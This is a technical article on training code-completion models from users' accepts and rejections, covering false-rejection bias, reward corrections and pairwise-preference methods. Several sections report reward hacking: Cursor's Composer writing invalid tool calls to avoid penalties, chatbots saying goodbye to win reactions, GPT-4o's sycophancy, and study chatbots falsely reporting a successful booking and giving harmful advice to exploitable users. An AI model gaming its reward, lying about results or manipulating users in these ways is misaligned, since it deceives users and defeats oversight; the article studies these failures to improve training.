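Other editors combine the two sources or avoid reinforcement learning. Sweep trained its Next-Edit v2 model with rankings from Claude Opus 4.5, plus penalties for code that does not parse and for changes the user has already undone. The model wrote too many defensive checks, so Sweep trained it further on what developers wrote in the 30 seconds after each suggestion, which raised acceptance by about 2%. Zed trained its Zeta2 model to imitate a larger model's predictions.

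| System | Source of the training signal | Role of users' responses |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepts and rejections | Train the model |
| RLinf, live mode | Accepts and rejections | Train the model, but no published results |
| RLinf, published test | DeepSeek-V3.1's scores | None |
| GitHub next edit suggestions | Volunteers' edits, then a large model's grades | Help decide which version to release |
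| Qoder NEXT | Accepts, partial edits and rejections | Train the model on a 24-hour cycle |
| Sweep Next-Edit v2 | Claude's rankings and fixed rules, then users' edits | Adjust the model's style |
| Zed Zeta2 | A larger model's predictions | Guide the release |

A judge reads every suggestion, so inattention causes no false rejections in its labels, but Sweep found that a judge's preferences can differ from users'. Sweep can also use its 30-second record to identify suggestions that the programmer ignored and then typed. Qoder NEXT, by contrast, logs ignored suggestions as "Explicit Reject", the same label it gives to presses of Escape.

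Live feedback remains uncommon in published work. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes completion systems whose rewards come from comparing their output with reference code. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), about a chat system in production, calls the effective use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open question. The system's developers used predicted user responses only to select training examples.

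### What false rejections do to the gradient

If c is the same for every suggestion, the average reward in Cursor's example is cq − 0.25. The difference in average reward between two suggestions is c times the difference between their values of q, so their order is right but the signal is weaker. The comparison with showing nothing also shifts, as it does with a display threshold. At c = 0.6, the model learns to show only suggestions that more than 42% of users would want.

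*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a method that generates several answers to one prompt and compares their rewards. In the version that does not rescale the rewards, label errors multiply the average gradient by 1 minus the sum of the false-accept and false-rejection rates, which equals c when there are no false accepts.

Researchers disagree about whether a weaker signal affects the final model. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that random errors only slow training, provided good answers get rewards more often than bad ones. Their experiments on Python programming tasks support this. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that a weaker signal makes the final model worse if training also penalises departures from the original model, because the reward shrinks while the penalty stays the same size. *Quantifying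 Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that extra computation did not close the gap for two small models learning school mathematics. Slower learning is also a practical problem for an editor, since each step requires more responses from users.

When c depends on the suggestion, more data doesn't help. The table applies Cursor's rewards to the earlier one-line completion and ten-line function.

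| | One-line completion | Ten-line function |
|---|---|---|
| True preference | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Accept probability | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Average reward from the log | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Average reward from true preferences | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Training therefore favours the one-line completion. A biased scoring model would favour it too, but a suggestion model also affects the next batch of data. As it suggests fewer functions, it collects fewer responses to them. If it suggests functions in only 1% of the situations where they might fit, the accepted ones have little effect on the average gradient, even if users have since started reading long suggestions more carefully.

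If c depends only on the situation, the model still ranks the suggestions within that situation correctly, but it may make suggestions too rarely. For a fast typist with c = 0.3, a suggestion with q = 0.7 has an accept probability of 0.21, so the model learns to show nothing.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested systematic false rejections on arithmetic problems. In one experiment, the checking program rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark. The models first learned to avoid the mark, then reached about the same accuracy as with a perfect checker. In a more extreme test, the program rejected every answer in English, and one model learned to answer in Chinese.

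The researchers classify these outcomes as delayed learning because the models still solved the problems. That is reassuring for arithmetic, where the format of a correct answer doesn't matter. In autocomplete, users might prefer the style they overlook if they noticed it, so a model that learns to avoid ten-line functions has not recovered.

### Which corrections carry over

The exact correction for a constant c also applies to rewards. Wang, Liu and Li (2018) adapted Natarajan and colleagues' method in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* by changing the rewards so that their average equals the true reward. In Cursor's example, a rejection still earns −0.25 and an accept earns 1/c − 0.25, which is 1.42 at c = 0.6, so the average is q − 0.25. For a suggestion with q = 0.4, the variance of the reward is 0.51, compared with 0.24 for true labels, so training needs about twice as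 many displays for the same precision.

El Mansouri and colleagues tried a correction of this kind with a reward model that wrongly rejected 39% of correct mathematical answers and wrongly accepted 2% of incorrect ones, error rates close to those in the worked example. Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 59.2% for one language model and from 70.9% to 73.2% for another. With so few false accepts, the correction mostly multiplies the differences between rewards by 1.7, so a larger training step or a weaker penalty for departing from the original model might have achieved some of the same gain.

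The corrected reward is also risky in an editor because it makes the model show suggestions that many users will overlook. A team could use the corrected reward to choose the text of a suggestion and the raw reward to decide whether to show it.

If c varies and the engineer knows c(x), the reward for an accept can be set to 1/c(x) − 0.25. The reward is then 1.00 for the one-line completion and 2.25 for the function, which gives the correct averages of 0.25 and 0.45. This is inverse-propensity weighting again, and it has the same problem when c is small. PPO, the training method in RLinf's live mode, limits how much each update can change the model. El Mansouri and colleagues found that limits of this kind stabilise training but do not remove the bias from wrong labels.

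Loss shaping needs more care. An engineer might set a penalty of 0.25 for pressing Escape and only 0.1 for continuing to type. If nobody presses Escape, the model will show any suggestion with an accept probability above 12%, so the smaller penalty also leads to more interruptions. Loss thresholds are riskier because they can again reinforce the model's mistakes.

Randomised displays suit this method because the policy already makes random choices with known probabilities. Audits still work, but the engineer must repeat them as the model changes. An error in c(x) affects what the model writes next. If the engineer assumes that c is 0.2 for ten-line functions when it is really 0.4, the average reward for those functions becomes 1.15 instead of 0.45, and training will favour them even where users would prefer a single line.

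## What goes wrong when acceptance becomes the target

If every programmer reads every suggestion and accepts each one they want, the response probability c is 1 and the log contains no false rejections. A model trained to maximise acceptance can still make worse suggestions, because people may want a suggestion that hardly helps them.

Suppose a language model writes a five-line function. Each line has a 90% chance of being right if the lines before it are right, and programmers accept only text that is entirely right. They would accept the first line alone 90% of the time and the whole function 59% of the time, so an editor that maximises the acceptance rate shows only the first line. The programmer then gets 0.9 accepted lines on average, compared with almost 3 if the editor shows the whole function. A better loss for predicting acceptance can't change this choice, because the editor's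 estimates of both probabilities are already correct.

The editor could go on to offer the other lines one at a time. Programmers would then accept 3.7 lines on average, but they would have to stop and check up to five times. The acceptance rate would be 90% instead of 59%, but the company still wouldn't know whether programmers prefer the interruptions.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly distinguishes estimating a reward from noisy feedback from training a model to maximise that estimate. In the second step, the model may learn to produce outputs that score better than their usefulness warrants, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Training also changes what the model writes, so an estimate that was accurate for the old outputs may be wrong for the new ones.

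Acceptance can also reflect the person more than the suggestion. In Hutchison and colleagues' programming course, students who pressed Tab more often did not pass more of the exercise's tests (a rank correlation of −0.10). This is weak evidence because the course used a single exercise and few students got intermediate scores. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* found that past acceptance helps predict future acceptance, so a company could raise its overall rate without improving its suggestions by showing more of them to people who accept often. If half of its suggestions go to people who accept 40% and half to people who accept 10%, the overall rate is 25%. Sending three-quarters of them to the first group raises it to 32.5%.

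### A model that prefers the first few words

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether choosing the suggestion with the highest predicted acceptance would favour short suggestions. They trained a model on the Copilot logs to predict acceptance from the preceding code and the suggestion, but not the programmer's recent behaviour. They then took 164 Python problems from HumanEval, a standard test set with a written description and a correct solution for each problem. The median solution was seven lines long.

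For each problem, the model scored every prefix of the solution. If the solution was `return np.mean(x)`, the candidates would include `return`, `return np` and so on up to the full line. The researchers also varied how much of the solution the model could already see, from none to the first three lines.

When the model could see at least one line, its top choice fell within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems, compared with about 33 if the choices had been spread evenly. For at least 40 problems, the top choice was the first token.

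The preference for short suggestions depends on the context, since it disappeared when the model saw only the description. The top choices were then spread almost evenly over the length of the solutions, with no significant difference from an even spread (p = 0.53). This is still a poor result, because a good model would usually have chosen the last candidate for each problem, which was the only complete solution.

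Mozannar and colleagues point out that the model learned only from suggestions Copilot had shown. If most of those were short, some of the bias could come from what Copilot tended to suggest instead of from the programmers. The model also received each suggestion as a fixed list of numbers from another program, which may have introduced its own bias. Fine-tuning a language model to predict acceptance might have given different results.

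No programmer saw the shortened suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have accepted them. The researchers' fuller model, which also used recent behaviour, gave low scores to single brackets and to completions of half-typed words, so a system using it might avoid the shortest suggestions. But length was still that model's second most important input, after Copilot's confidence.

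### GitHub's change of target

GitHub had the same problem with Copilot. Developers told the company that short, simple suggestions did not meet their needs, so it counted retained characters as well as accepted suggestions.

GitHub's newer completion model increased accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. If the number of suggestions stayed the same, each accepted suggestion left about 7% more text in the file on average. These gains can't all be attributed to the new targets, because GitHub also changed the training data and cut the delay before suggestions appear by 35%.

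GitHub trained this model partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding completions that compiled, followed the project's style, stayed on task and reduced manual work. An early version wrote completions that were too long and padded with comments, so GitHub penalised unnecessary comments.

The padding came from a different reward, so it isn't evidence that maximising acceptance produces long suggestions. It does show that switching from acceptance to a more thoughtful target can replace one problem with another. Comments are an easy way to add length because they don't stop code from compiling or make tests that run it fail.

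### Loopholes in the reward for Cursor's agent

Cursor's Composer is a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on a user's instructions. Jackson and colleagues train it on users' responses, as they do with Cursor Tab, and can release a new version every five hours. Before each release, they run standard tests to catch anything that has become worse.

Composer's full reward is unpublished, but part of it depends on the edits the model makes. In a live comparison, training increased the measure of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Response time also fell by 10.3%, which may have contributed to the drop in dissatisfied messages. The post does not include the number of users or a margin of error.

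Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. It reads files and runs commands by writing requests in a set format, called tool calls. The training program originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to write invalid calls when it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never received a negative reward.

Cursor Tab's simplified rewards can illustrate why a model might learn to break tool calls on hard tasks. Trying a task with a 10% chance of success would give an average reward of −0.15. If the model breaks the tool call instead, the example is discarded, which has the same effect on training as a reward of 0, so breaking the call is better than trying. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. Under the simplified rewards, a broken call would then get −0.25, so trying would be better again.

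If an autocomplete team discarded every silent rejection made within half a second, it would create the same loophole, because training would not penalize the model for suggestions that people dismiss at a glance.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Sometimes a question is the right response, but the reward never made editing the better choice. The team noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing much less often and changed the reward.

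Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely with live users but also more likely to be caught, because people who need working code will notice it. They compare each exploit to a bug report. The comparison is fair for exploits that irritate users, but less reassuring for those that users can't see. Their argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, and in both of these cases it did not.

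### When approval is the target in chat

Chat companies have published more about training models to win approval. The closest case to autocomplete is Meta's chatbot, because a missing reaction counted as a negative label. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a "Love" reaction. Meta trained a reward model on a million examples, of which 10% had a reaction and the rest were labelled 0.

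This reward model predicted users' reactions well. Meta used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained directly to win reactions. Its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in reactions Meta measured among real users. Meta then used the scores as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each.

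| Weight on predicted reactions | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, even when the user was still talking. Both trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. The version with the 28% gain scored 16% lower on Meta's own measure of helpfulness, although the paper's introduction says that training maintained helpfulness.

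False negatives probably contributed to this. People often left a reaction as they ended a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Users may have liked earlier answers just as much without reacting to them. In the terms used for autocomplete, c was higher for goodbyes. An accurate correction for c(x) might have removed some of the incentive, but it would not have removed the incentive to be cheerful if users preferred cheerful replies to more helpful ones.

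The other evidence from chat concerns explicit ratings. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

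OpenAI's GPT‑4o update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the user results and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the ratings alone did. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

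Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of ratings more clearly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models that played the users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when it admitted the error, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

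In another setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist. Only 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, such as support for taking drugs. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else proper advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

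The simulated ratings were designed to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what training can do with such ratings, not how many real people give them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some people do, based on more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had chosen to rate. Automatic classifiers flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a false theory or writing a personal message for the user to send. Users gave the flagged conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

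Ratings were much lower than average when users had already acted on Claude's words and regretted it. When users had adopted a false belief, ratings stayed above average, presumably because most of them hadn't realised it was false. We can't tell from the study how the same people would have rated a better answer. Sharma and colleagues also used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best of up to 32 answers to artificial prompts. This did not much change the number of harmful answers, so a bias in raw ratings need not carry over to a broader reward.

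These studies of ratings don't measure how many ignored suggestions are wrongly counted as rejections, because users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down deliberately. Flattery is also of little use in code, and a programmer can run the code to check it.

People reward what they can see at the time, and that lesson does transfer to code completion. The booking assistant earned good ratings by hiding a failure, and a completion can get accepted the same way, for example by catching every error and carrying on so that the code appears to work. A completion model also takes the surrounding file as input, so it might learn to recognise programmers who accept without checking and give them worse code. None of these studies tested this in code completion.

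### Remedies and what they cost

Teams that track several measures are more likely to notice when improving one makes another worse. At JetBrains, de Moor and colleagues use the share of code that comes from completions as their main measure, and it revealed a possible downside of their filter.

When the measures disagree, someone has to decide how much of one to give up for another. Meta chose its weights by trying several. With a weighted sum, a very high score for predicted reactions can make up for an unhelpful answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* suggests using the reaction score only when the helpfulness score is high, which should prevent a needless "bye" from earning any reward. Meta had not tested this rule, which would depend on the helpfulness score being right.

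Rewarding the model when users keep a suggestion, rather than when they accept it, means it no longer gains from text that users accept and soon delete. If the reward is the share of text retained, training is still biased towards short suggestions, such as a closing bracket, because people rarely delete them. Rewarding retention would also still reward mistakes that nobody notices.

Waiting longer for feedback gives users more time to find problems, but it slows training, and the rewards may apply to an out-of-date model by the time they arrive. Jackson and colleagues expect this trade-off to sharpen as agents take on longer tasks. Feedback will arrive less often, but users will be judging a finished result.

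Counting retained characters corrects the bias towards short suggestions but rewards padding. Suppose programmers accept a 40-character line half the time, for an average of 20 characters. Adding an 80-character comment lowers the acceptance probability to 40%, but the average rises to 48 characters. If the reward ignores comments, the padded version averages only 16, less than the plain line's 20, but the model also gets no reward for a comment that the programmer wanted.

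Penalties like this one work best against exploits that the developers have already seen. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning their choice of destination. Mixing in safety training data also did little to stop the harmful advice in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

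A penalty on the final result may also do little to correct a single mistake, because an agent can make hundreds of tool calls during a long task and one mistake barely changes the final reward. For a later version of Composer, Cursor inserts a written hint at the point of the mistake, such as a reminder of which tools are available. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the wrong tool, and training moves the model towards those new probabilities for that step alone. Something must still identify the mistake first.

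The most independent check is human judgement that isn't used to compute the reward. GitHub asks its own developers to use competing models side by side in their work and comment on readability, trust and taste. OpenAI had such a check for GPT-4o but overruled its findings. The company now says that concerns raised by these checks can block a release even when user tests look good, which means it will sometimes hold back a model that users would have liked.

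An autocomplete team could extend the end-of-session audit to accepted suggestions by asking programmers a day later whether each one had been worth accepting. If programmers regretted 10% of the suggestions they accepted, the team could estimate that rate to within about four percentage points from 200 answers. That is enough to catch a serious failure, but the team would need nearly 4,000 answers for each version of the model to reliably detect a rise from 10% to 12%.

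## Comparison with reward models trained on explicit pairwise preferences

Most reward models for chatbots learn from comparisons instead of accepts and rejections. A labeller reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A careful labeller will have read the losing answer, whereas a user who ignores a suggestion may not have read it. But comparisons are much scarcer than accepts and rejections, and they don't indicate whether either answer was worth showing.

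### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a score r and assumes that people's choices depend only on the difference between two scores. If h is the code around the cursor, and a and b are two suggestions for it, then

$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\sigma\big(r(h,a)-r(h,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

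If a scores 1 point higher than b, people should choose it 73% of the time. The training loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(h,\text{winner})-r(h,\text{loser})\big)$$

When suggestion a scores 1 point higher than suggestion b, the penalty is 0.31 if a was preferred and 1.31 if b was. The model needs pairs only during training and can score a single suggestion afterwards.

An accept label fits the same pairwise formula if "show nothing" is treated as an alternative with a fixed score of 0. The probability that the user prefers a suggestion with score r to nothing is then σ(r), and the loss becomes ordinary binary cross-entropy. An accept log is therefore a set of comparisons between each suggestion and showing nothing, but it also records a preference for nothing whenever the user isn't looking.

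### What cancels in a comparison

Suppose programmers who look at two suggestions choose A 42% of the time, B 28% and neither 30%. One programmer looks at 90% of the pairs on screen, and a faster typist looks at 30%.

| | Looks at 90% of pairs | Looks at 30% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A | 37.8% | 12.6% |
| Chooses B | 25.2% | 8.4% |
| Keeps typing | 37.0% | 79.0% |
| A's share of the choices | 60% | 60% |

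A looks three times as good in the first programmer's log as in the second's if we count only accepts, but its share of the choices is the same in both. Anything else that affects both suggestions equally, such as a difficult task or a bad moment, also cancels, because adding a term that depends only on h to both scores leaves their difference unchanged. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, note that two reward functions that differ only by such a term predict the same preferences and lead to the same best language model.

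Comparing two suggestions cancels out the effect of attention only if the user gives both equal attention. If people tend to skip long suggestions, a ten-line function will lose votes to the one-line completion beside it because some people won't have read the function. This problem may affect busy programmers' choices, but not those of paid labellers who have to read both suggestions.

Cancellation also discards information. A reward model trained only on pairs could add 5 to every score in one file and subtract 5 from every score in another without changing its loss. It can still choose the best of several candidates for one position in the code, but a fixed display threshold on its scores could be stricter in one file than in another.

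### Comparisons inside an editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected comparisons from programmers at work. Its VS Code extension shows two completions from different language models, one above the other. Tab accepts the top one, Shift+Tab the bottom one, and typing something else rejects both. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes, or about seven each.

An accept log grows much faster than a set of pairwise votes. The 535 programmers in the 2023 Copilot study each saw about 158 suggestions per week, and each suggestion produced an accept or a rejection. Copilot Arena's users averaged about half a vote per week. Many of them may have tried the extension only briefly, which would exaggerate the difference. But the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions, nearly 400 for every vote.

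Pairs also take longer to appear because the extension waits for the slower of the two models, and users voted less often as the delay grew. The researchers cut the median delay from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds by choosing fast pairs of models more often.

Inattention also affects the votes. Users chose the top completion 86% of the time. Chi and colleagues argue that this was not a reflex, since users took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top completion and 9 seconds to choose the bottom one. But users who read the top completion first and accepted it if it was good enough could have produced the same times. When the two completions were similar, users who chose the bottom one took longer, as if they were comparing them, but users who chose the top one did not. Some of the losing completions may therefore be silent rejections.

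The extension puts the completions in random order, so neither model gains from its position on average, but position bias still weakens the signal. Suppose programmers with no position bias would prefer model A's completion 70% of the time, and being on top adds a constant to a completion's score, large enough to win 86% of evenly matched pairs. Model A would then win 93% of its votes from the top position and 28% from the bottom, or about 60% overall. The researchers' Bradley-Terry fit has no term for position, so it would understate the gap between the models. A position term would be easy to add, since the log records which completion was on top.

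Chi and colleagues used the votes to rank ten language models, not to train a reward model. Their ranking had a correlation of at most 0.10 with rankings from three standard coding tests, and of 0.62 with coding votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Correlations between such short lists are imprecise, but these suggest that programmers' choices reflect something the tests don't measure.

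Paid labellers would not interrupt anyone's programming, but they would have to learn the code first. Dong (2024), in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors*, estimates that a labeller might need a day to understand a million-line codebase well enough to label one example. At that rate, 10,000 comparisons would take about 40 working years. Most suggestions need far less context, but a team would probably have to restrict paid comparisons to code that a stranger can understand quickly.

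### Correcting for wrong choices

People sometimes pick the worse output by mistake. The Bradley-Terry model already expects them to disagree about close pairs, but it doesn't allow for errors that are just as common when one output is clearly better, such as pressing the wrong key. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that a fixed share ε of the recorded choices are reversed, and correct the loss in the same way as *Learning with Noisy Labels*. If L(a, b) is the ordinary loss when a beat b, the corrected loss is

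$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(a,b)-\varepsilon\,L(b,a)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

As with silent rejections, the correction removes the bias but adds random variation. The last column shows roughly how much more data training needs to get the same guarantee it would have with error-free choices.

| Share of choices reversed | Weight on the recorded order | Weight on the opposite order | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
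| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.33 | −0.33 | 2.8 times |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | 25 times |

Chowdhury and colleagues designed the correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss and scores an output based on how much more likely the new model is to produce it than the original model was. The same correction works for training a reward model.

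The researchers tested both uses on film reviews. A small language model wrote several continuations of each review, and a sentiment classifier picked the more positive one in each pair. The researchers then reversed 40% of the choices at random. The table gives the classifier's average score for the trained model's reviews, where 1 is the most positive.

| Training data and loss | DPO | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
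|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% reversed, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% reversed, soft targets | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% reversed, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The correction recovered all of the lost performance with DPO and most of it with a reward model. The test favoured the method because the researchers knew the error rate, made the errors at random and left out pairs with similar scores. Assuming a fixed error rate is like assuming a constant c for silent rejections. The fixed-rate assumption fails if errors depend on the suggestions, as they would if labellers skimmed long functions.

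### Making pairs out of logs

Engineers can construct preference pairs from user behaviour without asking anyone to compare suggestions. Every way of doing this requires an assumption about what the user read.

The assumption is safest for a drop-down list. Bibaev, Golubev and colleagues (2022), in *All You Need Is Logs*, studied the older kind of code completion, in which a JetBrains editor lists the variables, functions and keywords that could come next. If the user picks an item, it gets a label of 1 and everything else on the list gets 0. The training loss compares the chosen item i with the whole list:

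$$-\log\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

For a list of two items, this is the Bradley-Terry loss.

The researchers also counted an item as chosen if the user typed it out in full. Under the editor's original ranking, users picked an item in 25% of sessions and typed a listed item in 42%. Counting only picks would therefore have lost nearly two-thirds of the usable sessions or recorded them as false rejections. The training data left out sessions in which the user cancelled the list or typed something that wasn't on it.

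Bibaev and colleagues trained a ranking model on one week of Python sessions and tested it on other users' sessions from the following week. It put the right item first 87% of the time, compared with 76% for the original hand-written rules. In a live test with 477 users, it reduced the average number of characters typed per completion from 2.07 to 1.83. Users also picked items in more sessions, 29% instead of 25%, but that increase did not meet the researchers' standard for statistical significance.

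This works because usually only one name is right. Someone who needs `count` doesn't want `counter`, whether or not they read that far down the list. With whole lines of code, several suggestions may be acceptable, so ignoring one is weaker evidence that it was wrong. Bibaev and colleagues say that which examples to treat as negative is an open question. Their cancelled sessions might have supplied useful negatives. Typed keywords such as `for` train the model to suggest words that people type almost without thinking.

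Recommender systems use a bolder version called Bayesian personalised ranking. It pairs an item a person has used with one they haven't and applies the Bradley-Terry loss, assuming that people prefer what they have used. This assumption is milder than treating unused items as bad, but the order can still be wrong. A film that someone has never heard of loses every comparison it appears in, even if they would have preferred it.

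Grey-text completion usually offers one suggestion at a time, so an engineer would have to pair an accepted suggestion with a rejected one from a similar situation. These pairs look like explicit preferences but contain no new information about attention. If two kinds of suggestion have accept probabilities p₁ and p₂, the first wins this share of the pairs:

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)}$$

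In the earlier example, users accept the one-line completion with probability 0.40 and the ten-line function with probability 0.28, so the completion wins 63% of the pairs. The function would have won 70% if every user had read every suggestion and accepted the ones they wanted. Matching the situations more closely, for example by typing speed, can't remove a difference in how often people read the two kinds of suggestion.

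An engineer can also pair an ignored suggestion with the text the programmer typed instead, and record the typed text as the winner. This assumes that programmers prefer what they write to what they were offered, which is reasonable only if they read the suggestion. The reward model may also learn to recognise human writing, since a person wrote every winner and a language model wrote every loser. It could then give high scores to human habits, such as abbreviated variable names, that have nothing to do with why the programmer kept typing.

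Edits to accepted suggestions make better preference pairs than ignored suggestions do. Someone who accepts a line and then changes part of it has almost certainly read it, and the two versions differ only where the user saw a reason to change the line. Such edits are also common. Students in Hutchison and colleagues' programming course edited about half of the suggestions they accepted. Some of these pairs will still be wrong, because the user's plan may have changed.

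### Training on unpaired good and bad labels

A team can also skip the pairs and train a language model on single outputs labelled good or bad. The best-known method is Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*. It takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. Like DPO, it compares the model's probability for an output with the original model's:

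$$s=\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)}-z_0\right]\right)$$

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the original. The setting β controls how quickly s approaches 0 or 1. The reference point z₀ estimates how far the model has moved from the original on average, and each training step treats it as a constant. The loss is λ_D(1 − s) for a desirable output and λ_U s for an undesirable one, where λ_D and λ_U are weights.

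Apart from the weights, this is the absolute-error loss described earlier, applied to a language model. For a suggestion with accept probability p, the average loss is a straight line in s, so training pushes s all the way up or all the way down. It pushes up if

$$p>\frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D+\lambda_U}$$

With the default weights of 1 and 1, the cut-off is 0.5, which is much too strict if accepts count as desirable and silent rejections as undesirable. At c = 0.6, a suggestion that 80% of users want has an accept probability of 0.48, so training would make that suggestion less likely.

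When one class is larger, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the weights so that the total weight on desirable examples is 1 to 1.5 times the total on undesirable ones. For the 240 accepts and 760 silent rejections in the worked example, an accept would weigh 3.2 to 4.8 times as much as a silent rejection, and the cut-off would fall to between 0.17 and 0.24. To promote exactly those suggestions that more than half of users want when c is 0.6, an accept should weigh 0.7 and a silent rejection 0.3, which are the weights that Natarajan and colleagues' method gives.

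A silent rejection can serve as an "undesirable" label if c is constant and the engineer chooses the weights to account for c. If c varies, no choice of weights will correct the order. The one-line completion always gets a stronger upward push than the ten-line function at the same s, because users accept it more often.

The paper's argument that the method tolerates noise doesn't settle this. The method's gradient shrinks when s is close to 0 or 1, so training largely ignores examples that strongly contradict the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that these examples may be mislabelled or may be correctly labelled but difficult, and a loss threshold has the same problem. They also prove that when people disagree about two outputs, equal weights favour the one the majority prefers. But when ignored suggestions count as rejections, the apparent majority may be people who kept typing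 without judging the suggestion.

Their experiments used cleaner labels. They split explicit comparisons into single examples, labeling the winner desirable and the loser undesirable. Language models trained this way matched or beat DPO at sizes from 1 to 30 billion parameters. One model still did so after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples and raised the weight on the rest to 13.3. In another test, they kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. A judge preferred the model's answers to reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO on the full data, although the margins of error were nearly four points each. These results show that a model can learn from unpaired labels, but not that it can learn as well from answers nobody read, because somebody had compared each losing answer with another one.

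### Evidence from code completion and chat

The most direct claim for code completion comes from Augment, a company that sells a coding assistant. Dong's 2024 post describes training a reward model on developers' actions in the editor, then using it to improve the completion model by reinforcement learning. This approach let Augment train the reward model on 100 times more data than it had in valid comparison pairs. According to the post, the gain on an internal benchmark about matched the gain from doubling the model's size or using ten times as much fine-tuning data.

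A later post from the same company, *Context beats modeling* (Shen and Agrawal, 2025), lists the gains from improvements to Augment's completion model on an internal benchmark. Learning from developer behaviour added 1.3 percentage points, less than using a better base model (1.5) or giving the model the developer's recent edits (2.6). The first post's comparison may still be accurate, since doubling a model's size doesn't always help much. Neither post explains how Augment labels an ignored suggestion or reports what a reward model trained on the comparison pairs alone would have achieved.

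Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained reward models on the messages people sent after a chatbot answered them. In a sample of 10,000 of these messages, 17% were negative, 1% were positive and 82% expressed no clear opinion. An automatic classifier sorted a much larger set into five levels of satisfaction. The researchers recovered some positives from the unclear group and discarded the rest, which left 186,000 examples. Discarding unclear messages is like treating most ignored autocomplete suggestions as unknown rather than as rejections.

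Their larger model has 8 billion parameters. The table compares its accuracy with the best result on each benchmark from eight existing reward models, which had mostly learned from large sets of pairs.

| Benchmark | WildReward | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 64.6% |
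| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

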